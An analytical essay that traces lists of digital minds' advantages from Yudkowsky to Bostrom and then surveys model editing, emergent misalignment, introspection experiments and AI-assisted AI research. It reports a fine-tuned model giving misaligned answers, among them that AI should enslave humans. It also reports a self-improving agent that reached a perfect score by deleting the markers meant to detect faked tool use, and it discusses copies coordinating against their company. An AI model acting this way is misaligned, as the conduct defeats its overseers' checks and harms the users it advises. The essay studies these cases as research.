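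Muehlhauser and Salamon called a set of AI copies or near-copies a "copy clan". They wrote that such a clan, given shared goals, would not face certain coordination problems that limit people. If its tasks can run in parallel, a clan with a hundred times the income could buy a hundred times as many productive hours per day by paying for more hardware, which a person whose salary rose a hundredfold could not do. The clan, or the people controlling it, could then invest the gains in developing better AI. Under Amdahl's law, any part of a task that can't run in parallel limits how much extra hardware can speed it up.

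Copies may also duplicate each other's work and share blind spots. One commenter imagined a clan researching a subject, with each copy taking a different page of search results and following up whatever references looked interesting. Because the copies have the same interests, they would read the same papers more often than members of a human team would. The commenter also worried that a billion Einsteins might ignore quantum physics because each expected little from it. A clan could reduce the duplicated reading by keeping a common record of who has read what. A shared blind spot is harder to fix, because no member would think of assigning anyone to it.

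Another commenter proposed an eighth advantage, self-transparency. An AI that saved occasional snapshots of itself, along with all its inputs, could reconstruct any past state exactly and find out how it had made a mistake. It could also run slightly different versions of itself from the same starting state on the same puzzle, so any difference in the results would come from the change. Psychologists can't do this with people, who remember the first attempt. The proposal revives Yudkowsky's item on introspection in a form that is easier to achieve, because it requires only the saved snapshots and inputs.

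### Bostrom's hardware figures

Bostrom's ten advantages, five in hardware and five in software, come from *Superintelligence* (2014), which reached a far larger public than the earlier lists. *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, a page by the research group AI Impacts, consists almost entirely of Bostrom's passage. The ideas are still in use. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It*, describes possible minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, never need sleep, copy themselves and trade experiences.

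The first of the hardware items is the speed of the parts. Yudkowsky had already noted that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and Bostrom pointed out that a 2 GHz processor is ten million times as fast. The neurons' limit restricts how many steps a brain can take in order. At its peak rate a neuron fires once every 5 milliseconds, so if each step of a thought has to wait for neurons to fire in the step before, half a second has room for

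0.5 / 0.005 = 100 steps

Bostrom wrote that anything the brain does in under a second can't use much more than a hundred sequential operations, and perhaps only a few dozen. People recognise a face in that time, so recognising a face must be a short procedure that enormous numbers of neurons carry out in parallel. Many useful algorithms can't be split up like this. Bostrom thought that a mind could do many tasks far more efficiently if it combined the brain's parallel pattern-matching with fast sequential processing. The limit on sequential operations applies only to quick thoughts, since a person doing long division on paper can work through thousands of steps, though slowly.

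The factor of ten million compares individual parts, so a digital mind would not necessarily think ten million times as fast. In *Superintelligence 5*, an October 2014 post in Katja Grace's online reading group on Bostrom's book, commenters discussed how much goes on inside a neuron between firings. One argued that changes in a cell's genes and proteins may be part of how it processes information. If so, a computer would need many operations to do the work of one firing. Bostrom granted that the brain's total computing power still compared favourably with that of digital computers, although the best supercomputers had reached the range of plausible estimates for the brain.

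His second item, internal communication speed, has a better example than Muehlhauser and Salamon's. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres per second. Suppose that a brain is to work as a single unit, and that this requires a signal to get from any part to any other and back within 10 milliseconds. The one-way trip can then take 5 milliseconds, so the widest possible brain is a sphere of diameter

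d = 120 × 0.005 = 0.6 m

and its volume is

V = πd³/6 ≈ 0.11 m³

An electronic system could occupy about 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, the size of a dwarf planet and eighteen orders of magnitude larger than a biological brain could be with the same signal delay. That figure corresponds to signals travelling at about 0.7 of the speed of light, and at full light speed the volume would be nearly three times as large. Fast signals therefore let a mind get bigger without getting slower, which answers the commenter who saw no use for them beyond quick reactions.

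The example doesn't explain the size of human brains, since 0.11 cubic metres is the volume of more than 80 of them. But the volume varies with the cube of the signal speed, so at Muehlhauser and Salamon's 75 metres per second it falls to about 0.03 cubic metres. Many fibres in the brain are much slower, and at 10 metres per second the sphere would be only 5 centimetres across, narrower than a real brain. Nobody is likely to build a computer the size of a dwarf planet, so in practice signal delay won't limit the size of a digital mind.

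Bostrom's third item is the number of computational elements. Humans have somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons, in a brain about three and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's, while computer hardware can grow up to very high physical limits. He also mentions that a sperm whale's brain is five times as large as ours, which shows that size alone doesn't produce intelligence.

The fourth advantage is storage. Bostrom used an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits (125 megabytes), roughly a hundredth of what a cheap smartphone held in 2014. People can also keep only four or five chunks of information in working memory, which holds what they are thinking about at the moment. Bostrom admitted that comparing this directly with a computer's memory would be misleading, but he thought it clear that digital minds could have larger working memories and might therefore grasp at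 a glance relationships that humans have to work out slowly.

The *Superintelligence 5* discussion includes a good reason for doubt. If working memory only stored things, a sheet of paper would already extend it. But suppose that the mind compares every item in it with every other. The work then grows roughly with n², and going from five items to nine makes it about three times as great. If the mind tries every possible order of the items, the work grows with n factorial:

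9! / 5! = 362,880 / 120 = 3,024

Four extra items would then take three thousand times as much computing, and adding memory chips would not help. Nobody in the discussion knew which description fits people, or whether a digital mind would have to work the same way. Another commenter replied that a computer can read or overwrite a library's worth of text in seconds, which would be a large advantage even if the number of chunks stayed small.

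The fifth item covers the remaining hardware advantages. Transistors are more reliable than neurons, so a digital mind would need less duplication to guard against errors. Processors don't tire after a few hours or start to decay after a few decades, as brains do. Engineers could also add millions of sensors, or use hardware they can reconfigure for each task.

### Bostrom's software advantages

Bostrom's example of editability is close to Muehlhauser and Salamon's. Researchers could add neurons to one area of an emulated brain, or make its neurons more or less excitable, and see what happens. On duplicability, he adds a comparison with children, who start out helpless and remember nothing of what their parents learned, whereas a copied program starts with everything the original had learned.

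In listing goal coordination, Bostrom made a small but important change to the definition of a copy clan. For Muehlhauser and Salamon, a clan was a set of copies, and shared goals were a further condition. Bostrom defined it as a group of identical or almost identical programs "sharing a common goal", and wrote that such a group would avoid the coordination problems of human groups. That claim is close to a truism, because his definition already includes the common goal. Under this definition, one has to decide whether copies of a given program share a goal before calling them a copy clan. Readers who remember only that copies form copy clans will have assumed that they do.

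Bostrom treated memory sharing as a separate advantage from copying. In his example, a billion copies of a program could periodically synchronize their databases, so that all of them "know everything that any instance learned during the previous hour". A billion copies live through about 114,000 years of experience in an hour. Bostrom estimated that an adult brain stores a billion bits. If each copy stored new information at the rate of a person who reaches that total in 70 years, the hour would produce about 1.6 × 10¹² bits, or 200 gigabytes. A computer network could deliver that much to each machine, so the quantity of data is not an obvious obstacle.

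Making use of the data is harder. Bostrom added that direct transfer requires "standardized representational formats", meaning that each mind has to store what it knows in a form the others can use. He thought that not every pair of digital minds could therefore swap knowledge easily, and that first-generation emulations in particular could not. He did not expect this problem among copies of a designed program with a database.

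His last item is new modules, modalities and algorithms, which is close to Sotala's mental modules. Bostrom suggests new modules for engineering, programming and business strategy, which people have to think about with what he calls clunky general-purpose cognition.

### What moved between the lists

The table matches items by content, since the writers often used different names for the same thing. A dash means the list has no separate item for that advantage.

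| Advantage | Yudkowsky | Sotala | Muehlhauser and Salamon | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many steps in sequence | Massive serialism | Serial speed | Increased serial depth | Speed of computational elements |
| Fast internal signals | – | – | Communication speed | Internal communication speed |
| More hardware | Absorbing new hardware | Parallel power and memory | Increased computational resources | Number of computational elements |
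| More memory | – | Part of parallel power | – | Storage capacity |
| Precise, durable parts | Strengths of computer hardware | – | – | Reliability, lifespan, sensors |
| Copying whole minds | – | Copying | Duplicability | Duplicability |
| Changing a mind | Self-improvement | Better algorithms; editable motivation | Editability | Editability |
| New faculties | New senses; features evolution never tried | New mental modules | – | New modules, modalities and algorithms |
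| Shared purpose | – | Perfect co-operation | Goal coordination | Goal coordination |
| Shared knowledge | Agglomerativity | Superior communication; transfer of skills | – | Memory sharing |
| Fewer human failings | Dropping unhelpful drives | Three human handicaps | Improved rationality | – |
| Access to one's own thinking | Introspection; blending of deliberate and automatic processes | – | – | – |

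Yudkowsky's list omits copying, but every later list includes it. Self-improvement was an item for Yudkowsky and a category for Sotala, but Muehlhauser and Salamon, like Bostrom, discussed it separately as something that the other advantages might lead to. Sotala has three items on human bias, Muehlhauser and Salamon have one, and Bostrom has none among his ten. After Yudkowsky, introspection appears only in the commenter's suggestion about snapshots.

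Sotala had treated tiredness as a problem of the mind, which an emulation could solve by restarting from a rested copy. Bostrom instead listed freedom from tiredness as a hardware advantage, because microprocessors don't get tired. This seems to be a mistake. Yudkowsky had already warned that a mind need not have the strengths of the chip it runs on. A faithful emulation of a brain after a night without sleep would be exhausted even though its processors don't tire.

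### Three assumptions

The advantages a particular kind of mind would have depend on whether it runs on a computer from data that people can save, whether somebody understands its design, and whether its copies want the same thing. Any of these could be true without the others, and Bostrom's division into hardware and software doesn't show which advantages the mind would have in each case.

Copying, exact snapshots, fast signals and the extra speed from running the same program on a faster machine need only the first assumption. An emulation would have all of these even if nobody understood how it thought. Using extra hardware to run more copies also needs only the first assumption, but using it to make one larger mind or a larger working memory requires understanding how the mind works.

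Adding new mental modules or deliberately building in better rationality requires understanding how the mind works. Sharing memories requires this too, or at least a format in which one copy's new knowledge can be found and added to another's. If two identical copies of an emulation ran for an hour, nobody would know which of the changed synapses held the new memories. Whether editing requires understanding depends on the kind of edit. Bostrom's experimenters, who adjust an emulation and watch what happens, need good tests and spare copies but no theory. A programmer who wants to change one belief and leave the rest alone needs to know where that belief is and what depends on it.

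The third assumption supports only goal coordination, but that item matters a good deal. A company whose copies merely do their jobs can still replace all of them with the one that earns 10% more. To act together against the company, the copies need a common aim of their own, and neither copying nor a transparent design gives them one.

### Hanson's printed response

Robin Hanson wrote the response that follows Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter, and a later post, *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, reproduces it. He disputed none of the seven advantages but argued that they hardly mattered. In his account, humanity's power has grown at an accelerating rate over the long run, and values have changed faster whenever power grew faster. Because people live at least as long as before, each generation shares the world with descendants who are more powerful than itself and whose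 values it increasingly dislikes. Hanson took a passage warning of machines that surpass people at everything from science to social charisma, and replaced the machines with "descendants". He thought the worry applied just as well, because it makes little difference whether our descendants are machines or flesh.

Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted to slow progress towards more capable AI until people knew how to give a machine stable and desirable goals. They preferred a transparent design, with a clear place to specify those goals, and were wary of emulations and of opaque programs produced by evolutionary methods. Hanson called this approach "value totalitarianism", by analogy with governments that sacrifice growth to keep political control. He doubted that it was feasible, because transparent AI would have to arrive early and be efficient, and either every team would have to choose good values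 or the first successful team would have to choose them and then stop all the others. He disliked the concentration of power this implied, but admitted that the option deserved consideration.

Hanson's practical objection, about transparency, is stronger than his comparison with human generations. Children grow up for years among the people they will replace, and they cannot be copied a million times in a few days. The advantages on the list are therefore relevant to how much time the older generation has and how united the younger one is. Commenters under the post added that human generations seldom have both the ability and the wish to exterminate their parents. Another objection, in the post itself, is that calling a nuclear weapon our "child" would be no reason to treat it like one. None of this answers Hanson's point about transparency. Muehlhauser and Salamon's plan for controlling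 AI required a design that people understood, and several of the advantages they list assume the same, so opaque AI would weaken both the plan and part of the list.

Hanson later described a "local" intelligence explosion, in which a small team with tiny resources finds one big innovation in its AI's architecture and pulls rapidly ahead. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes this account in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* and counts Hanson among the best-informed critics of that scenario.

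### How much more minds would help

The reading group spent much of its discussion on the value of having more thinkers. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. Someone ten times as fast finds it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately find it only a little sooner than one person would.

One commenter was much more pessimistic about the benefit of adding more scientists. They had used four lists of important advances to calculate that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. Total recognized output would then hardly depend on how many people work in science. The commenter blamed how science is organized, saying that scientists can read only a small fraction of what others publish and mostly read papers that are already well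 known.

Others thought that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. A physicist who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, described the first prize-winning experiments as fairly simple. A few years later, a publishable experiment required stacking several flawless sheets with wires in exact positions and then destroying the surface underneath. The physicist also asked whether anyone believed that science would progress as fast if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. That seems a fair challenge to the claim that the number of researchers doesn't matter, but it doesn't show that a thousand times as many researchers would make a thousand times as many discoveries.

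The two explanations have different consequences for digital minds. If the trouble is that nobody can keep up with the literature, memory sharing would help directly, and a billion synchronized copies might be worth far more than a billion human scientists. If the easy discoveries have already been made, the copies would face the same harder problems as everyone else, and some of those problems take time that thinking can't shorten. Another commenter pointed out that a superintelligent drug developer would still have to wait years to see what a treatment does to patients.

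A commenter in the following week's discussion, *Superintelligence 6*, questioned whether these advantages would arrive suddenly. Bostrom had suggested that a human-level AI able to read extremely fast would quickly learn a great deal once it had access to the internet. The commenter asked why such an AI would not already have read most of the internet while it was still a stupid program learning to read.

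## From source code to weights: editing and self-improvement since 2012

The commenter who asked why Bostrom's fast-reading AI would not already have read most of the internet came close to predicting what happened. Language models acquire their abilities from a large part of the internet's text, which affects every advantage that depends on deliberately changing a mind. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, still explained editability by the fact that people can modify source code quickly, unlike DNA. A language model has source code, but it mostly specifies how to combine the input with the weights. A programmer can rewrite the code to make the model run faster, but the code doesn't contain the facts the model has learned, such as where Paris is.

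The weights are easy to change too. Anyone who has the file can set the 731-millionth weight to 0.02 and later restore the old value exactly. But no document records what that weight does, and there may be no short description of it, because each weight contributes to the model's output on many unrelated subjects. Programmers can usually understand the code they edit, because whoever wrote each line knew what it was for, but training produces weights that people can change without understanding. To edit a network precisely, researchers first have to find out by experiment which parts matter for what they want to change.

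### Rewriting one fact

The best-known attempt at a precise edit is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) and tested it mainly on GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. To make the model say that the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, is in Paris, for example, they would first look for the part of the network that supplies "Seattle".

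They do this by running the network three times. In the first run they enter "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record all the network's internal states, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for each token. In the second they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", so the network will probably get the city wrong. In the third they keep the noise but restore one of the recorded states, at one layer and one token. The effect of that state is the probability it brings back:

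effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one state restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward module, which processes each token's numbers separately. At that position, the feed-forward modules had an effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward modules in the middle layers recall facts about a subject once the network has processed its full name.

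They then treat one matrix of weights in such a module, W, as a memory. The matrix turns a list of numbers k, the key, which represents the subject, into another list v = Wk, the value, which carries what the network has learned about that subject. To find the key for the Space Needle, k\*, they run the name through the network after 50 short random openings and average the results. To find the new value, v\*, they search for numbers that make "Paris" likely when they substitute them for the module's output. The search also has to leave the network's continuation of "Space Needle is a" roughly as it was, so that the Space Needle remains a tower. Finally, they change the matrix:

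W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C records which keys are common in ordinary text, and using its inverse reduces the damage to other memories. Multiplying W_new by k\* gives exactly v\*, so the Space Needle now gets the new value. For any other subject, with key k, the output shifts by

s × (v\* − Wk\*), where s = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The number s measures how much the two keys overlap. If a subject's key gives s = 0, the edit doesn't affect that subject. If the key of another Seattle landmark gives s = 0.3, that landmark gets 30% of the shift intended for the Space Needle. In GPT-2 XL the matrix has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns, so editing one fact changes nearly all of its roughly ten million weights, each by a small amount, whereas a programmer can make a chess program value bishops more highly by changing one number.

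Meng and colleagues tested the edits on CounterFact, a set of false facts they compiled for the purpose. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The paraphrase score is the same share when the question is reworded. The neighbourhood score is the share of questions about similar subjects, such as other things in Seattle, for which the model still gives the correct answer a higher probability than the new one. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100%, 96.4% and 75.4% on these measures, and the unedited model's neighbourhood score was only 78.1%. Plain fine-tuning of one layer on the new fact had the same efficacy but a neighbourhood score of 40.4%. In one example, Meng and colleagues edited the model to say that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. It then described him as the inventor of the first vaccine, but still said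 that the physicist Robert Millikan worked in astronomy, an error it had also made before the edit.

Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying how networks store facts, not as a practical way to update them. It edits one fact at a time, and only in one direction. After an edit to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", the model may still complete "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" as it did before.

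It is also unclear how much the method depends on finding where the network stores a fact. Meng and colleagues reported that edits worked best in about the layers where their tracing had found the strongest effects. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared tracing results with edit success for individual facts and found that the tracing results were almost useless for predicting which layer was best to edit. An edit can therefore succeed somewhere other than where the fact seems to be, so its success is weak evidence that anyone understands how the network stores the fact.

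### The facts that should follow

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether editing one fact in a model also updates related facts. For example, if Lionel Messi moves from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, he also changes leagues and probably countries. The test included only successful edits and questions whose underlying facts the model could recall before the edit, so the model had the information to work out the new answers.

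The editing methods averaged between 38% and 66% on these tests. They did well when the question used another name for the same person, such as Prince Roger Nelson for the musician Prince, but often failed when the answer required a further step, such as naming the profession of a newly added brother. With ROME on a model called GPT-J, accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects but 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because more facts depend on popular subjects. In roughly three quarters of the ROME failures that Cohen and colleagues examined, the edited model avoided answering or gave a new wrong answer instead of keeping its old one. *ChainEdit* (2025), which tries to solve the problem with explicit logical rules, still describes logical consequences as the most challenging category.

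Cohen and colleagues got better results without changing the weights, by putting the new fact at the start of the prompt after the words "Imagine that". On LLaMA, this beat ROME by 29 percentage points on average. It isn't a lasting change to the model, since the sentence has to be in the context every time. But people can read, correct and delete the sentence, which makes the text they supply the most editable part of a language model system.

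Edited models can also fail on simple negation. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, changed a model's answer for the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, then asked it to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". It still answered "English". They tested nine editing methods on four sets of facts. With MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts at once, a Llama model gave the new answer to 98.2% of the ordinary questions in one set and to 69.4% of the negated ones. When they edited in the negated statement instead ("is not English"), the model still gave "English" as the mother tongue in 81.5% of cases.

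They concluded that editing mostly creates a shortcut from the name to the new word that ignores the words in between. Their claim that all nine methods collapse on all four sets is too strong, since on one set the Llama model gave the forbidden answer to only 4 to 8% of negated questions. Language models have also long had trouble with "not", so editing may not have caused all of these errors. But Liu and colleagues also ran a test without negation, in which they asked an edited Qwen model whether the new statement was true or false. After MEMIT edits to the first set, it was right only 37.3% of the time, although it had completed 93.4% of the same statements correctly. We wouldn't ordinarily say that a person had changed their mind if they said Darrieux's mother tongue was English and then denied it when asked.

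### Why the early scores were so high

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, edited a model to correct its wrong answers, then tested it as they would any question-answering system. The six editing methods averaged 38.5% accuracy, whereas earlier work had reported about 96%. One method lowered the average by scoring 1.2%, but the best still reached only 61.1%, and ROME scored 58.5%.

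Much of the difference came from how earlier researchers had run their tests. Under a procedure called teacher forcing, the tester supplies the correct earlier words at each step, whatever the model produced. If the correct answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", a model that would have started with the wrong name is given "Wilhelm Conrad" and only has to add "Röntgen". Testers also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer. One edited model, asked when April Fools' Day ends, began correctly with "April 1st" but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd", and the old tests would have ignored the second half. In one comparison on Llama-3-8B, ROME scored 95.4% when Yang and colleagues cut the answers off at the right length, and 47.8% when the model had to stop by itself.

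Yang and colleagues got these figures by making each edit to a fresh copy of the model, but knowledge goes out of date continually. After 1,000 edits in sequence, ROME's success rate in the realistic test was 0.1% on each of the three models, and the models had also lost nearly all their ability to answer unrelated questions. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) had already described two phases of this decline. The model first slowly loses earlier edits and gets worse at other tasks, then abruptly stops working.

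Newer methods last much longer. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, found that the durable ones share a step which they call lifelong normalization. Before each edit, the method rescales the internal numbers it works from, using the running average m and spread σ of all the edits so far:

z_scaled = (z − m) / σ

This keeps any single edit from being unusually large and reduces interference between successive edits. Two editing methods that used it kept working through 20,000 edits to a Llama model but collapsed when Ma and colleagues removed it. Early edits also helped later ones by improving the estimates of m and σ. *HiEdit* (2026) also reports strong performance up to 20,000 edits with its own method, in a comparison where some older methods scored close to zero after 8,000. Collapse after a thousand edits was therefore a fault of particular methods rather than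 a general limit of trained networks.

But a model can stay usable while getting worse in other ways. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, made 1,000 edits to a Qwen model and then asked about facts that the edits had not touched. After a gentle form of fine-tuning, the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, did not change, but the model had become worse at deciding which documents to rely on. When Anand supplied a correct, an outdated and a deliberately misleading document for each question, accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1%. Random weight changes of about the same size had almost no effect on a related measure, so the editing itself was probably responsible. Anand worked alone and with small models, and on a second model the size of the effect varied threefold with the order of the edits.

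In the same experiments, three of the five combinations of model and method fell to the level of guessing on MMLU, while tests of the edits themselves still showed 100% success. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to edit a mind safely, because whoever makes an edit will check the intended change but has no complete list of what else to check.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers rarely change a model one fact at a time. They fine-tune it, and this works well enough that companies rely on it to make models polite or good at following instructions. Developers can therefore still edit motivation, as Sotala described, but they do it by supplying examples, which gradient descent uses to compute the changes to the weights.

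*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) showed how far such a change can spread. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers requests for code with programs that contain security holes, and doesn't mention the holes. The examples included no opinions about people or AI. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, they classed about 20% of its answers as misaligned, including harmful advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to these questions.

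Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. Nor did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security, so that the assistant was no longer deceiving anybody. A natural explanation is that the original training strengthened something general, close to the character of an assistant who harms its users, because this was an easy way for gradient descent to make the examples more likely. The experiment shows that people can read every training example and still fail to predict what the training will do. It doesn't show that every narrow fine-tuning is dangerous, since most of the model's answers were still normal and the 20% figure depends on the choice of questions.

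Sotala's example of motivation gone wrong was an emulation that deliberately gives itself a delusion. Here neither the model nor the researchers chose the new character. A mind that fine-tuned itself to improve its own programming would run the same risk, and would then judge the result with the altered weights.

### Introspection and the sense for code

Yudkowsky had hoped for a mind that could observe its own workings and adjust them. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested a small part of this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). A model trained on many human descriptions of inner life can produce a convincing description of its own internal states whether or not it is true, so Lindsey put a known state into the network and checked whether the model could report it.

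To do so, he recorded the network's internal numbers on a prompt about some concept and subtracted the average over prompts about other things, which left a pattern for that concept. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to the network's states during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether it noticed one. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models in the experiment, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials when the pattern was added at the layer and strength that worked best. In 100 trials without an injection, it did not claim to notice anything. In some of the successes, the model reported an injected thought before it had written a word about the concept, so it could not have inferred the thought from its own text.

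In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to write it. The model normally answered that the word was an accident. When he also injected the matching concept into its earlier internal states, it more often said it had meant the word and made up a reason for it. So its answer depended partly on those states and not just on how odd the word looked. The made-up reason also shows that a report can draw on real internal states and still be false.

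A success rate of 20% under favourable conditions is evidence that the model has some access to its internal states, but Yudkowsky described much greater access. The model sometimes detected a strong planted pattern. It did not observe how it encodes a concept or how its attention moves, and it could not give a useful process more computing power. Lindsey could record every internal state, alter it and run the same conversation again. For now, researchers have much better access to a network's workings than the network itself has. A model could use the same research tools on a copy of its weights, but it would then be studying itself as its makers do.

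Yudkowsky expected designers to give AI a sense for code by building a "codic cortex", as Sotala expected them to design new mental modules. Language models instead learned to program from the code in their training data, and developers then improved the skill with further training, including practice on problems where a computer can check the answer. Nobody designed a separate module for code, and the same weights produce both programs and ordinary prose. Yudkowsky was closer on the timing, since models became very useful at programming while they were still unreliable at many things that people find easy.

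Developers do add new parts around a model. They connect it to a calculator, a search engine or a program that runs code, and they write software, called scaffolding, that manages its calls to these tools. Such a tool does some of what a mental module would, but the model has to use it through text, as a person uses a calculator. The tool doesn't become part of the model's intuition, unlike the chess search in Yudkowsky's example, which would have become part of Kasparov's.

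### Systems that change part of themselves

Yampolskiy distinguished kinds of self-improvement that are easy to confuse. In one kind, a program can optimize its own settings but soon runs out of gains. He imagined running an optimizing compiler on its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes the gain would be zero. In the earlier model, each improvement makes possible another r times as large. Here r is 3/20, or 0.15, so all the later passes together would add less than a fifth of the first gain. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working example of recursive self-improvement.

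Since then researchers have built systems that change one part of themselves and leave the rest alone. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own training data. The model reads a passage and writes notes on what follows from it, and software then fine-tunes the model on those notes. The researchers test the updated model on questions about the passage without showing it the passage again, and use the results to train it to write more useful notes. The model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly with no new training, 33.5% after fine-tuning on the original passages, and 47.0% after fine-tuning on its own notes, once it had been trained to write them. Fine-tuning on notes by the much larger GPT-4.1 gave a slightly lower score than that.

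SEAL changes its own weights, but only by generating the notes it is trained on. People wrote the procedure that turns those notes into new weights and chose the test. Like other models edited repeatedly, SEAL gets worse at questions about earlier passages as it learns new ones.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a programming agent that does the reverse, rewriting the code around its language model while the model's weights stay fixed. This code, called scaffolding, lets the model edit files and run programs. One change, for example, added a better tool for viewing files. The researchers test each new version on programming tasks and keep an archive of versions for later ones to build on. Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on a set in several programming languages.

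The name refers to the Gödel machine, an older theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that would rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving mathematically that the change was an improvement. Yampolskiy counted it among the brute-force approaches, which he considered infeasible in practice. Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with tests, so their system is close to the trial and error on copies that Sotala proposed in answer to Loosemore. This works for scaffolding because scaffolding is readable source code, the kind of material the old lists described.

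The tests have to be good, however. In one case the researchers asked the system to stop its agents from pretending to have used a tool, and one version got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect the pretence. The language model does the rewriting, so its fixed weights also limit how good the rewriting can get. Better scaffolding helps the model use more of the ability it already has, which is what Yudkowsky told Baum better methods do for people.

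### Self-improvement as a job

Yampolskiy also described an indirect form of recursive self-improvement, in which the AI is part of a team with human scientists. He thought a limited version already existed in 2015, because researchers were using steadily better software to write AI programs. He was reluctant to call it self-improvement, since the scientists stayed the same.

The software's share of that work has since grown a great deal. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that its model Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged into its own software in May. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as measured in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude does this under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The company reported no sustained doubling of its pace from this help.

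These figures are less contradictory than they look. Amdahl's law applies to a research company as well as to a computer. If Claude did 26% of the work in no time at all, and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

The company would have to save half of the total time to double the pace. This calculation is rough, because a given share of the work may not take the same share of the time, and cheap labour lets a company try things it would otherwise have skipped. The share of code written by a model is an even weaker guide. A model may write four fifths of the code while people spend most of their week deciding what to build, waiting for experiments and arguing about the results.

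Kirgis and colleagues studied the parts of research that are hard to measure in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two case studies are too few to estimate a success rate, and authors may be especially strict about work on their own subject. Still, the results fit the third stage in Yudkowsky's account of AIs and programmers, in which the AI does a significant part of the work and humans supply most of the creativity.

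*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, considers what would happen if AI did all AI research and development. It assumes that nobody adds any computer chips, so progress has to come from software, which includes training methods, data and scaffolding. It estimates that software improvements have recently halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every six months. In this scenario, each halving would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.

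Whether progress then speeds up depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. This can be measured by r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. If efficiency has doubled every six months while effort doubled every nine months, r is 9/6, or 1.5. One doubling of the AI workforce then leads to one and a half further doublings, and progress accelerates. If effort had to double every four months for the same gains, r would be 4/6, or about 0.67, and progress would slow. Yudkowsky and Sotala had no way to estimate r. Forethought compares past software progress with growth in the number of researchers and concludes that r is probably above 1.

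Researchers also got far more computing power during those years, which weakens the comparison. Some of the progress attributed to their effort may have come from larger experiments, and that help would stop with a fixed stock of chips. Forethought accepts that months-long training runs and limited computing power for experiments would slow progress, but replies that better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments and training need. That is reasonable, but nobody knows whether they would do so quickly enough.

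The old prediction is arguably coming true. AI systems now do much of the programming for their successors, and a more capable successor can do more of it. If one counts the company and its models together as the thing that improves, this meets Yudkowsky's definition of strong self-improvement, in which the improvements also improve whatever is making them. Baum's objection that human culture had always worked this way is weaker here than it was in 2006, because human brains hardly changed as culture grew, while AI companies replace the network that does the programming with each new model.

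On the other view, this is ordinary research done faster. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and most people would not call that a machine improving itself. A company trains a new network from data, tests it and decides whether to use it. This takes people, electricity and months of computing, and a shortage of any of them can delay it. No model reads its own weights to find and correct faults. Yudkowsky's seed AI was supposed to understand its own design, but nobody can yet say that language models, or the people who train them, understand how the models work.

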